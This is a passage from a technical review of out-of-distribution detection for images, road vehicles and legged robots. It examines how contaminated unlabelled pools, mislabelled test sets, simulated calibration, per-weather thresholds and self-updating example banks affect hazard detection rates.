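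K-means always returns two groups, even if the pool contains no hazards. It minimises the spread within the groups, and when hazards are rare, cutting the normal images in half may leave less spread than separating the hazards. Suppose normal losses follow a bell curve and all hazards have one lower value. If hazards make up 10% of the pool (ε = 10%), separating them leaves less spread only if they lie more than about 3.4 standard deviations below the normal average. At ε = 0.1%, they would have to lie about 26 standard deviations below it. A designer who replaces the threshold with k-means therefore still depends on hazards being common, much as with FUN-AD in factory inspection.

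*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) also uses gradients, but with medians. It takes the median of each gradient component over the pool and compares these medians with the average gradient for labelled normal images. It then calculates how much removing each pool image on its own would reduce the distance between the two, removes the images that would reduce it most, and repeats until the distance stops falling. The removed images become the candidate outliers.

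Statisticians like the median because a few extreme values hardly move it, but this is a drawback when the aim is to find those values. If 2% of the pool are hazards and all lie on one side of the normal images in some component, the median of that component moves only from the middle of the normal values to their 51st percentile. If 50% are hazards, it moves to the edge of the normal values.

The theory has the same weakness. Abbas and colleagues bound the share of hazards that an ideal version of the filter fails to remove, and one term of the bound is $(1-\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$. When ε is below 1/3, that term alone is greater than 1, so the bound is uninformative. The practical settings also assume many hazards. Abbas and colleagues removed at least 4,000 images per step in every setting they tried. In a pool of 50,000 images with 50 hazards, at least 3,950 of the first 4,000 removed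 would be normal.

The next table gives average FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as the normal data. In each test, the hazards in the pool came from the same collection as the test hazards.

| Method | ε = 10% | ε = 50% | ε = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 18.89% | 14.26% | 7.10% |
| WOODS | 7.80% | 6.74% | 3.64% |
| SAL | 1.88% | 1.40% | 1.75% |
| LoD | 1.63% | 1.05% | 0.65% |
| Medix | – | 5.42% | – |

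Abbas and colleagues compared Medix with WOODS and with many methods that use no unlabelled pool, but not with SAL or LoD, which both do better than Medix at the same ε. Medix also lost its advantage over WOODS in one test on ImageNet-1k, where Medix missed 7.53% of texture photographs and WOODS missed 5.43%.

These benchmarks are easy in one respect, because photographs of house numbers or textures differ from CIFAR images in style as well as content. Geng and colleagues therefore also ran tests in which normal images and hazards came from the same collection, for example with six CIFAR-10 categories as normal and the other four as hazards. At ε = 10%, LoD's average FPR95 over four such tests was 13.41%, compared with 19.18% for SAL and 37.86% for WOODS. On TinyImageNet, the hardest test, even LoD missed 47.61% of the hazards. These results are probably more relevant to vehicles, because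 a strange object on a road is usually seen through the same camera and in the same light as everything else.

### A test on apple leaves

Shah tested WOODS on a practical task, recognising diseases in photographs of apple leaves, using 15,675 images in five categories. The unlabelled pool combined 1,505 leaf images with 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects that classifiers tend to misjudge with high confidence, so about half the pool were outliers. The test hazards were cars, textures and flowers. The table gives the AUROC.

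| Method | Outliers used in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | None | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes-or-no output per category | None | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| WOODS | 1,600, mixed with leaves and unmarked | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 1,600, marked | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 1,600, marked | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |

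WOODS did much better than plain confidence. But simply giving the classifier an independent yes-or-no output for each disease category worked almost as well without any unlabelled pool, and better on flowers. Shah also reports false positive rates, at a 95% true positive rate, of 60% to 86% for WOODS and 21% to 31% for energy fine-tuning. Shah doesn't say which class is positive, so these may be false-alarm rates rather than miss rates.

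The comparison with energy fine-tuning is uneven because that method had labels showing which images were outliers. Part of the gap comes from WOODS lacking those labels, and part may come from the difficulty of training it. In Shah's first attempts, the penalty for false alarms kept growing until the classifier's validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah stabilised training by slowing the penalty updates a hundredfold, raising α from 5% to 10% and capping the penalty. The final results come from small searches over settings on a single computer, and a more thorough search might have improved WOODS's results.

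Shah expects deployed systems to collect a higher proportion of outliers than the 50% in this pool, which would help WOODS further. That may happen with a phone app that people point at anything, but a road camera would collect a far lower proportion.

### When the labelled set is not clean or not comparable

All these methods need a labelled set that contains only normal images. Suppose a share η of it consists of the same kinds of hazard as the pool. The limit that WOODS works under becomes

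$$(1-\eta)\times\text{false-alarm rate} + \eta\times\text{detection rate} \le \alpha$$

Flagging hazards now uses up part of the allowance. With η = 2% and α = 5%, a good detector can still flag every hazard, and its false-alarm rate drops to about 3%. With η = 10% and the same α, it can flag at most half of the hazards.

A worse problem is that flagging hazards is the better use of the allowance only if their share of the pool, ε, exceeds their share of the labelled set, η. If the shares are equal, the two sets have the same distribution, and every detector that uses up its allowance flags exactly α of the pool, so training has no basis for choosing between these detectors. If η is larger, training favours flagging normal images over hazards. The shares are equal when a designer assumes that half of a recording is normal and uses the other half as the pool. When ε is 0.1%, one overlooked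 hazard per thousand labelled images is enough to remove the signal.

The normal images in the two sets must also be alike. If the labelled images show daylight and the pool was recorded at night, the detector can flag the entire pool without any false alarms on the labelled set. At ε = 0.1%, 999 of every 1,000 images it is rewarded for flagging would be ordinary night scenes. SCONE, a 2023 extension of WOODS, adds a margin meant to keep the detector from rejecting altered views of known categories. Shah left SCONE out of the study because stronger alterations made the leaves unrecognisable.

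### When new hazards differ from those in the pool

The table compares tests in which the pool and the test hazards came from the same collection with tests in which the pool held random web images.

| Method | Normal data | Test hazards | FPR95, same source | FPR95, different source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOODS | CIFAR-10 | Six collections | 3.13% | 8.87% |
| WOODS | CIFAR-100 | Six collections | 9.50% | 53.38% |
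| SAL | CIFAR-10 | Five collections | 0.71% | 7.50% |
| Medix | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.16% | 41.29% |

On CIFAR-100, the plain energy score, which uses no pool, missed 73.60% of the hazards. WOODS reduced that by about 20 percentage points with a pool of web images, and by 64 with hazards from the same source as the test hazards. Most of the benefit came from having the same kind of hazard in the pool. The near-perfect figures for SAL and LoD on CIFAR-100 also come from tests with hazards from the same source, so they are weak evidence of how well either method would detect an object that no vehicle has recorded.

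The hazards in a road recording are far less varied than random web images, since hundreds of frames may show the same ladder. A detector trained on those frames could learn to recognise that ladder but miss a mattress. Some developers add variety by pasting objects from other photographs into road scenes.

A detector's design affects how well it handles hazards unlike those in the unlabelled pool. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested a version of WOODS that replaces the energy score with a small separate network. On CIFAR-100, this lowered FPR95 from 9.50% to 6.45% when the test hazards came from the same source as those in the pool. They expected the network to do worse on unfamiliar hazards, and report seeing this in some experiments. The energy score already works moderately well before any training on outliers, whereas a new network learns to detect them only from the pool.

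### Settings chosen with known outliers

The pools in these studies were unlabelled, but the researchers used known outliers to choose settings. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tuned WOODS on a validation set that included images from the same collection of 300,000 web images as the pool's outliers. Abbas and colleagues chose Medix's stopping rule and its number of removals per step to maximise detection. Shah used 400 images from ImageNet-O to set the margins for energy fine-tuning.

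A designer without known outliers could try to choose settings with the same equation that WOODS uses. Among candidate detectors that flag a share α of held-out normal images, the one that flags the most images in a held-out part of the pool should be the best. This works when ε, the share of hazards in the pool, is 10%. When ε is 0.1%, a detector that catches ten percentage points more of the hazards flags only one more image per 10,000, so random variation would usually determine which detector is chosen. The alternative is to have people label some of the pool, which requires deciding which items they should look at.

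Bad settings do not always matter. With house numbers as the hazards and CIFAR-100 as the normal data, Medix's FPR95 stayed between 0.16% and 0.68% for three combinations of settings, but those hazards were easy to detect and matched the ones in the test. Shah's first WOODS runs show that poor settings can also ruin the classifier itself, which a designer would notice by checking it on labelled normal images. That check would not reveal a detector that had trained smoothly but learned the wrong outliers.

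### The threshold still needs clean data

Training on the pool improves the scores, but the designer still has to set an alarm threshold. The FPR95 figures in this section are measured at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is far too high for the road camera, and none of these studies reports miss rates at a false-alarm rate like 0.01%.

The unlabelled pool cannot serve as the reference set, because the detection rate still could not exceed α/ε, however good the scores were. The labelled training images are also unsuitable, because training has lowered their scores, so a threshold based on them would probably raise too many false alarms on new images. The designer needs additional labelled normal images that were not used in training.

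## Detectors in road vehicles and robots

A CIFAR photograph can be classed as a whole as normal or hazardous because it mostly shows one thing, but a single frame from a road camera can contain both normal objects and a hazard.

Vehicles usually find objects with an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object and assigns it a class. Suppose a detector's only classes are car and pedestrian, and a training image contains five cars, two pedestrians and a ladder lying in the road. Annotators draw boxes around the cars and pedestrians but not the ladder. During training, the network proposes regions that might contain an object, and any region that matches no labelled box counts as background. The loss therefore penalises the network for reporting the ladder, as it would for reporting empty road as an object.

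An OOD detector attached to an object detector normally scores only the objects that the object detector outputs. Once the object detector has learned to ignore ladders, a new ladder gets no score, rather than a lower one, so no threshold can flag it.

Sorting whole frames into normal and hazardous does not solve the problem, because a single frame can contain both kinds of object. If a frame shows a ladder and seven ordinary objects, counting it as normal puts the ladder in the normal data, while counting it as a hazard puts the seven ordinary objects among the hazard examples.

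The contamination rate also depends on whether the detector scores objects or whole images. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, used a pre-trained model to look for objects outside the labelled categories in 10,000 BDD-100k images. They counted 8,129 such objects, which made up 4.2% of all objects and appeared in 1,652 images (16.5%). If all these objects were in the reference set and the target false-alarm rate were 1%, the ceiling α/ε would be 24% for a detector that scores objects and 6% for one that scores images.

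Many of these objects may be harmless. *DriveOSS* (2026), a collection of three-dimensional road scenes, separates hazards from harmless objects by location. An object outside its 19 known categories counts as an outlier if it is on the drivable surface or right beside it. A fixture away from the road, such as a bench or a bin on the far pavement, gets the label "other-object". A detector that uses only appearance cannot make this distinction, because a bin looks much the same on the road and away from it.

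Annotators overlook known objects too. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a search for pedestrians missing from the labels of KITTI, a driving dataset. Experts audited 200 random images with corrected labels and found only two arguable omissions. People can apparently label one known category almost completely, but objects without a predefined category are harder to label this thoroughly.

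### Outliers pasted into road scenes

Some driving systems use semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns each pixel a category. Designers often train these networks to flag anomalies by outlier exposure, pasting objects from general image collections into road scenes. The collections also contain ordinary road objects, so the network can learn to flag a normal car.

In *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021) took outliers from ImageNet-1k, which also contains things found in ordinary road scenes. Its categories include cabs and streetcars, and its backgrounds often show buildings and vegetation. The researchers used 544,546 images that came with a box around an object, and labelled only the pixels inside the box as outliers. This excluded much of the background, but cabs were still labelled as outliers.

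Bevandić and colleagues relied on ordinary road images to outweigh the remaining labelling errors, filling each training batch with about equal numbers of road images and outlier images. Suppose cars fill 7% of the road pixels and 0.5% of the outlier pixels. With equal numbers of each, one car pixel in fifteen is labelled "outlier", so a well-trained network gives an unmistakable car an outlier probability of about 7%, far below the 50% threshold at which they flagged a pixel. With 30 outlier pixels for every road pixel, the probability would be 68%, and the network would flag cars.

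The experiments also show why a detector has to learn from mixed frames. The table gives average precision, which summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous. Both tests used the same road images as normal data.

| Outliers used in training | Test on whole unfamiliar images | Test on animals pasted into road scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None (classifier confidence) | 55.6% | 5.0% |
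| Whole images only | 98.9% | 3.5% |
| Whole images and pasted patches | 99.3% | 34.9% |

After training on whole images, the network detected unfamiliar images almost perfectly, but it was no better than a plain confidence score at finding an unfamiliar animal on a familiar road. A designer who tested it only on whole images would have missed this weakness.

Real obstacles were harder to detect than pasted ones on the Fishyscapes benchmark. With its threshold set to catch 95% of the pixels in pasted objects, Bevandić and colleagues' network also flagged 2.4% of normal pixels. At the same detection rate for real obstacles on the road, it flagged 36.9%. Size explains part of the gap, since the real obstacles were small and the network made its predictions at a quarter of the image's resolution. The network may also have learned to recognise the edges that pasting leaves, which would help only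 with pasted objects.

The 36.9% false-alarm rate came from training with patches that covered between 0.1% and 10% of the image. With patches fixed at 5%, the rate was 76.9%. Combining the network's outlier probability with low classifier confidence reduced the rate to 22.2%, which is still far too high for a vehicle.

Later systems choose their outliers more carefully. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network trained on 2,975 road images from Cityscapes, with outlier objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The designers used only COCO categories that differ from Cityscapes' 19 road categories. This excludes cars but would allow benches, which have no Cityscapes category. The network would then learn to flag benches anywhere, including those that *DriveOSS* treats as harmless.

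*ClimaOoD* (2025) offers an alternative to cut-and-paste, with more than 10,000 synthetic images of anomalies in six driving scenarios and varied weather. Training on them improved precision and recall. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), notes that different methods use different outlier collections, which makes it hard to tell how much the choice of collection matters. The method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) needs no additional training, so it doesn't use an outlier set that could be contaminated.

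### Unknown objects from driving video

Driving video already contains many objects without labels. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, used them to train an object detector to recognise what it does not know. For each known object in a frame, their method, STUD, builds one artificial unknown:

1. Choose three other frames at random from within nine frames of the current one.
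2. In each of these, compute the energy score of every region that the network proposes as a likely object. Keep only the middle fifth, from the 40th to the 60th percentile.
3. Measure the squared distance $s_j$ between the features of the known object and those of each remaining region.
4. Average the features of these regions, giving each a weight proportional to $e^{s_j}$.
5. Train the network to give the known object a low energy and the average a high one.

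The weights are larger for regions that look less like the known object. If only two regions remained, at squared distances of 1 and 3, their weights would be 12% and 88%.

The second step is meant to leave out known objects, which would teach the network to reject cars, and plain background, which is too easy to learn from. Du and colleagues tested it with BDD-100k as the normal data and two sources of unfamiliar objects. The table gives FPR95.

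| Regions used | Everyday photographs (COCO) | Street scenes (nuImages) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.2% | 83.5% |
| Lowest fifth by energy | 61.4% | 82.3% |
| Middle fifth | 52.2% | 77.6% |
| Highest fifth by energy | 65.9% | 88.5% |

Using the most suspicious regions gave the worst result. SAL also selects the most suspicious images in its pool, but its pools contained whole images of unfamiliar things, whereas the highest-energy regions in a road video may show mostly sky or tarmac.

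On the COCO photographs, STUD missed about 52% of objects, compared with 63.1% for the best competing method. On street scenes, which are closer to driving conditions, the best competitor missed 79.0%. STUD's lead was only 1.4 points, less than the 3-point variation between its training runs. The object detector's accuracy on known objects fell slightly, from 31.0% to 30.5%.

In STUD, Du and colleagues count every object without a label as unknown, including trees and buildings, so the method does not need rare hazards in the video and avoids the shortage of outliers that limits WOODS when ε is small. But it learns mostly from ordinary roadside objects, and it takes a fifth of the proposed regions even when a frame contains nothing strange. It also considers only regions that the network proposes as likely objects, so a ladder that the network has learned to treat as background may never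 become a candidate.

### Known objects in the hazard test set

To measure misses, researchers run the object detector on images that supposedly contain no known objects. Anything it reports there as a car or pedestrian is a mistake, and the OOD detector should flag it. Each report that the OOD detector fails to flag counts as a miss.

Wu and colleagues checked a widely used test set of this kind, adopted from the work on VOS. Of its 1,852 images, 104 (5.6%) contained known objects. Those images held 220 such objects, equal to 13.8% of the detections that an object detector trained on BDD-100k made on the test set. The paper's headline figure of "up to 13%" therefore refers to objects, not images.

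If the OOD detector correctly accepts a real car in one of these images, the evaluation counts a miss. Let $q$ be the share of reported objects that are really normal, and $m$ the true miss rate. With a threshold that lets 95% of normal objects pass,

$$\text{measured miss rate} = (1-q)\,m + 0.95\,q$$

With $q$ = 13.8%, an OOD detector that misses 50% of hazards would appear to miss 56%, and a perfect one would appear to miss 13%.

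Removing the mislabelled images lowered the measured miss rate by 5.6 percentage points for BDD-100k, close to the formula's prediction. For PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the drop was 9.9 points, more than the formula would predict at a similar miss rate. Wu and colleagues removed whole images, so they may also have discarded some unfamiliar objects that were hard to flag.

The mistake penalises good object detectors most. If the test images contain ten cars, a detector that finds nine will have more false "misses" counted against it than one that finds six. A designer could therefore choose the worse system, or lower the alarm threshold to reduce misses that were counted in error.

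The normal images had the opposite fault. Wu and colleagues found camels and penguins in the images used to set the threshold. If the object detector mistakes a camel for a known animal, the camel's high score raises the threshold, just as hazards do in any contaminated reference set. They did not measure how far such objects shifted the threshold, because checking nearly 200,000 reported objects by hand was impractical.

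Wu and colleagues measured the effect of another group of high-scoring objects, birds and other known things with unusual shapes or colours. Removing these from the PASCAL-VOC data lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 from 53.8% to 44.7%. But unusual birds are still normal inputs, so part of the gain, as with Naive-Trim, comes from a lower threshold that would cause false alarms on more than 5% of normal inputs in use. They recommend reporting results both with and without such objects.

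### Fewer false detections, but also fewer alarms

Wu and colleagues also retrained the object detector itself. They collected about 2,000 images of things that resemble the known categories without belonging to them, and trained the detector to treat these things as background. They built two new test sets of 1,000 images each, using software to screen out known objects. The table shows the combined results on both sets for YOLOv10, a fast object detector, trained on BDD-100k. The last column is the difference between the counts with and without the OOD detector.

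| System | False detections that remain | False detections that the OOD detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,367 | – |
| Original with OOD detector | 734 | 633 |
| Retrained | 218 | – |
| Retrained with OOD detector | 127 | 91 |

The paper reports a 91% reduction, from 1,367 to 127. Retraining alone reduced the number by 84% and lowered accuracy on known objects by about one percentage point.

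A false detection here means that the network labelled an unfamiliar object as a known one, such as a horse as a pedestrian. The retrained network makes fewer of these mistakes because it outputs no detection for the horse. The OOD detector then has nothing to flag, and its alarms on the test images fell from 633 to 91. Outputting nothing is correct where the network had detected a bird in an empty patch of leaves, as sometimes happened. But a car might brake for a horse misclassified as a pedestrian. If the network treats the horse as background, nothing triggers braking unless another sensor detects the horse.

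In one experiment, retraining on 100 images of horses cut the number of "pedestrians" reported on other horse images from more than 1,000 to about 300. The same process hides the unlabelled ladder, but here the designers used it on purpose. The 91% figure is good evidence that the network makes fewer false identifications, but it does not show that a vehicle would notice more hazards.

### Thresholds from simulated runs

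A designer can keep unnoticed hazards out of the reference set by creating it in simulation, where software places every object in the scene. In *REDACT*, Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026) did this for a four-legged robot that climbs over obstacles guided by a depth camera, which records distances instead of colours.

The robot's network divides each depth image into a grid of 24 cells and uses each cell's features to predict a summary of the whole image. A cell's score is the distance between its prediction and the median prediction of the other 23. Each cell has its own threshold, the 99th percentile of its scores on clean simulated frames.

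Kirdwichai and colleagues took one random frame from each of about 3,500 simulated runs. Frames from a single run would be too alike to satisfy the exchangeability that the conformal guarantee requires. Collecting the runs took about 15 minutes.

When a cell's score exceeds its threshold, the robot ignores that cell and keeps walking using the others. If more than 18 cells exceed their thresholds, it ignores only the six with the highest scores, so it always has some cells left to use. The false-alarm rate is therefore less critical than in a detector that alerts a driver. With 24 cells and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, up to 24% of normal frames could lose at least one cell, which a robot can tolerate but a driver receiving alarms that often could not.

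Clean thresholds did not make every fault detectable. The number of flagged cells distinguished clean frames from frames with a simulated hanging vine at an AUROC of 95%, but for random noise across the whole image the AUROC was 51%, about chance. The noise affects all the cells, so the median shifts along with the individual predictions and no cell stands out. Ignoring flagged cells raised the success rate in runs with vines from 39.0% to 65.7%. It made almost no difference with noise, which the robot already handled well.

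The thresholds are correct only if real scores resemble simulated ones. If the simulated scores followed a bell curve and normal frames from a real forest scored half a standard deviation higher, the false-alarm rate for each cell would be 3.4% instead of 1%. If they scored half a standard deviation lower, the rate would be 0.2%, and the robot would tend to keep more faulty cells. Dropping cells also changes how the robot moves, and therefore what it sees next, but the robot dropped no cells during the calibration runs. Kirdwichai and colleagues call their calibration approximate for this reason.

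In real trials, the robot cleared hurdles with unfamiliar pillars beside them in all five attempts, while two competing systems failed every time. It crossed each of two forest logs in seven out of ten attempts, and sometimes slipped on their smooth surfaces. The trials tested the complete system and did not compare it with a version that kept all its cells, so they are weak evidence that the simulated thresholds carry over to real conditions.

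### A threshold for each kind of weather

Calibrating on real images avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but conditions still vary among the images. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) keep an ordinary object detector's boxes only if their confidence reaches a threshold set separately for each kind of weather. They count a miss when a labelled vehicle, two-wheeler or person has no correct box, so the method does not cover unlabelled hazards such as a mattress.

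For each kind of weather, they take $n$ labelled images and choose the highest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le 20\%$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the average share of objects missed per image. The second term allows for the small sample. With 128 foggy images, for example, the measured miss rate must be at most 19.4%. If new images come from the same conditions, the expected miss rate is then at most 20%.

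A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, and meeting the 20% limit on misses there meant 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The object detector failed to find 11% to 18% of the objects at any usable threshold, which left little room for further misses within the limit.

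Taylor and colleagues therefore propose fixing the number of false alarms that a designer would accept to avoid one miss, λ, instead of fixing the miss rate. The system should then keep any box whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1+λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10. With λ fixed, separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought almost no benefit. Their total error, counting each miss as λ false alarms, was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. The calibration of the probabilities still depended on the weather. In fog, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off were real, so the system was discarding boxes that it should have kept.

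Separate thresholds also require the vehicle to detect which conditions it is in, but the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

Splitting unlabelled calibration frames by weather can concentrate the contamination. In the earlier example, a strange object appeared in 0.8% of the frames from an hour's recording. If that hour was foggy and belonged to a ten-hour recording with no other hazards, the object would appear in 0.08% of all the frames. That is just below the breaking point for a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but a threshold set on the foggy hour alone could catch at most 12% of similar frames.

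## Detectors that update themselves from unlabelled inputs

A vehicle that drives into fog or a new city could keep its detector up to date by storing examples from its own camera. Nobody labels these examples, so the detector decides which are normal and which are hazards, then uses them to judge later inputs. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) worked out how mistakes accumulate in such a detector and measured the damage they cause.

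### Banks of stored examples

The stored examples form a bank. A normal bank holds inputs that the detector judged normal, and a new input scores high if it is far from them. An outlier bank holds inputs that the detector judged to be hazards, and a new input scores high if it is close to them.

A detector that wrongly adds an input to its bank becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. If it stores a ladder, which is a hazard, in a normal bank, later ladders get lower scores and are more likely to be stored too. The same happens in an outlier bank when the detector stores a normal input, such as a picture of glare on a wet road, as a hazard. Later pictures of glare then score higher and are more likely to join the bank.

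Balachandran's test detectors process inputs in batches and store a fixed share of each batch. The normal-bank detector stores the inputs that look most normal, and the outlier-bank detector stores those that look most unusual. Because the share is fixed, the outlier-bank detector stores inputs even when a batch contains no hazards.

### A model of the feedback

Balachandran follows one number, the impurity ρ, which is the share of the bank's entries that are wrong. After each batch,

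$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho + \frac{\text{entries added}}{\text{new size of the bank}}\,\big(\text{wrong share of the added entries} - \rho\big)$$

Suppose a bank has 900 entries, of which 90 are wrong, so its impurity ρ is 10%. If the detector adds 100 entries and 30 of them are wrong, the bank has 120 wrong entries out of 1,000, and ρ rises to 12%. ρ rises whenever the share of wrong entries is higher among the new entries than in the existing bank, and falls when it is lower.

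The chance that a new entry is wrong depends on the current impurity. Balachandran found that a straight line described this relationship well:

$$q(\rho) = a + b\rho$$

Here $a$ is the chance of a wrong admission when the bank is clean, and $b$ measures how strongly existing errors cause new ones. If $b$ is below 1, impurity settles where $q(\rho) = \rho$, which gives

$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

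or 1 if this fraction exceeds 1. If $b$ is 1 or more, the bank eventually fills with wrong entries however small $a$ is, provided it is above zero.

With $a$ = 0.02 and $b$ = 0.5, feedback doubles the basic error rate of 2%, and the bank settles at an impurity of 4%. If the bank started with 20% wrong entries, only 12% of the next entries would be wrong, so impurity would fall towards 4%.

Balachandran's measurements, averaged over all conditions, gave $a$ of about 0.05 and $b$ of about 0.945. Only one in twenty entries admitted to a clean bank would be wrong, but the equilibrium impurity is $a/(1-b)$ = 0.05/0.055, or 91%. This result is sensitive to small changes in $b$ because $1-b$ is so small. With $b$ at 0.90, the impurity would settle at 50%. Balachandran describes the measured case as complete poisoning, though separate fits for four groups of data imply final impurities between 85%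 and 100%.

The model also implies that cleaning the bank once helps only temporarily, because impurity returns to the same equilibrium. For the same reason, a bank that starts out worse than the equilibrium should improve. In an image-classification test in *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026), memories began with every entry in the wrong category, and by the end of the stream 66% to 73% of entries were right. *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) rules out such a recovery by assuming that new entries are never better than the bank they join.

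### Measuring the collapse

Balachandran tested both kinds of bank in 96 settings, which combined different encoders (networks that turn an input into a list of features), normal data and outliers. The inputs were images, text and documents. The tests used stored features, and none of the streams came from a road vehicle or a robot. Hazards made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of each stream and arrived either at random or in clusters. The starting detector used nearest-neighbour distances.

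With clustered arrival and contamination of up to 10%, normal inputs came to make up more than 90% of the outlier bank, and the detector's AUROC averaged 16.3 percentage points lower than without updates. Balachandran then repeated all 96 settings with new random seeds. Under the same arrival and contamination conditions, the average loss was 11.4 points, and 84% of the new runs did worse than the detector without updates. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but the choice of seeds in the first runs does not explain the collapse.

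Clustered streams with only 1% hazards were the worst case; the outlier bank reduced AUROC in all 96 settings, by up to 41 points. With its alarm threshold unchanged, the detector also came to flag almost nothing. An engineer who watched only the number of alarms from a vehicle could mistake this for safe roads.

A smaller quota reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The table gives average AUROC losses in twelve settings, with clustered arrival and contamination of 1% or 5%.

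| Share of each batch stored | Loss with outlier bank | Loss with normal bank |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.2 points | −0.1 points |
| 10% | 15.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 28.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 30% | 30.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 36.7 points | 1.9 points |

### Why rare hazards did more damage

An outlier bank does worse when the stream is cleaner. Balachandran's separate fits for each contamination rate show why. The last column follows from the fitted values.

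| Hazards in the stream | $a$ | $b$ | Equilibrium impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

When hazards make up 1% of the stream, 94% of admissions to a clean outlier bank are already wrong, and feedback raises that share very little. The quota causes most of the errors because most batches contain too few hazards to fill it.

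In the road camera's hour of 36,000 frames, 300 show a strange object. Suppose the detector takes batches of 64 frames and stores the seven most unusual from each in a bank, or about 3,900 an hour. The object stays in view for half a minute, which covers at most six batches, so the detector can store at most 42 frames of it and about 99% of the bank is normal. A better scoring function cannot lower that percentage, because the calculation already assumes that every frame stored from those six batches shows the object. If the 300 hazard frames were instead scattered through the hour, the bank could contain all of them and still be 92% normal.

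Live data often arrive in clusters. *BP-TTA* (2026), a paper on classifiers that adapt to a stream, notes that single batches are often highly imbalanced when successive inputs are related.

Even a bank that starts clean would quickly accumulate normal frames. Under the fitted values for 1% contamination, if the camera's bank held 700 entries and replaced seven at random with each batch, it would be halfway to its final impurity after about 70 batches, or less than eight minutes. The normal frames it stored would be the most unusual ones, such as those with glare or heavy shadow. Similar frames would then score higher and could outrank real hazards, especially hazards unlike anything in the bank.

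Feedback matters most at intermediate hazard rates. When 10% of inputs are hazards, it raises the share of new entries that are wrong from 17% with a clean bank to 74% at equilibrium. The average slope of 0.945 is a misleading measure of feedback's strength at other rates, because the share of wrong new entries in a settled bank equals the bank's impurity. Pooling settled banks from streams with different contamination rates therefore gives points close to the line $q(\rho) = \rho$, even if feedback is weak in some of them. Balachandran also attributes the slope to the fixed quota rather than to any property of the encoders.

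### Why the normal bank lost less

The normal-bank detector stores the inputs that look most normal, and when hazards are rare, nearly all of these are normal. With 1% hazards, the bank's impurity stayed close to zero. On the same clustered streams, with up to 10% contamination, the detector's AUROC fell by an average of 2.6 points in the first runs and 2.8 in the repeat.

Feedback in the normal bank grows stronger as hazards become more common, as it does in the outlier bank. The measured $b$ was 0.04 with 5% hazards, 0.56 with 10% and 0.96 with 50%.

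A small average loss could still hide a serious failure on one kind of hazard. The hazards most likely to enter a normal bank are those that look normal, like the grey tarpaulins in the earlier example. If the detector already misses most tarpaulins, adding more of them to the bank will hardly change its AUROC, but it will make the remaining ones harder to catch.

When Balachandran added thousands of truly normal items to the bank, AUROC also changed by less than half a point. A designer using similar features would therefore risk contaminating the bank for little improvement in detection.

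### What earlier studies reported

Earlier researchers had reported large gains from storing test inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, introduced AdaODD, which keeps training images, presumed normal inputs and presumed outliers in a single bank. It multiplies the distance to a stored outlier by a weight, 5 in the CIFAR-10 tests, so that a close match with an outlier raises the score instead of lowering it. In the earlier two-number example, a stored ladder reduced a new ladder's score to 0.5, below the 0.71 of ordinary road. With a weight of 5, the new ladder would score 2.5. The weight also raises the scores of ordinary road images if one is wrongly stored as an outlier. A new road image at a distance of 0.3 from it would score 1.5.

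AdaODD reduced FPR95 from 30.77% to 7.24% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, and from 53.97% to 15.97% with ImageNet. However, the main tests fed the detector only outliers, so it could not store a normal input as an outlier by mistake. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on normal images and outliers shuffled together, and the results hardly changed. For example, FPR95 for house numbers rose from 2.17% to 2.32%. They mixed whole collections of outliers with the normal images, so this test did not cover rare hazards.

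AdaODD has no quota and stores an input as an outlier only if its score passes a set level. This helps when a batch contains no hazards, but when hazards are rare, most of the stored outliers can still be normal inputs. In the ImageNet tests, the level was the alarm threshold, which flags about 5% of normal images. In a stream of 9,900 normal images and 100 hazards, the detector would at first flag about 495 normal images and at most 100 hazards, so at least 83% of its stored outliers would be normal images.

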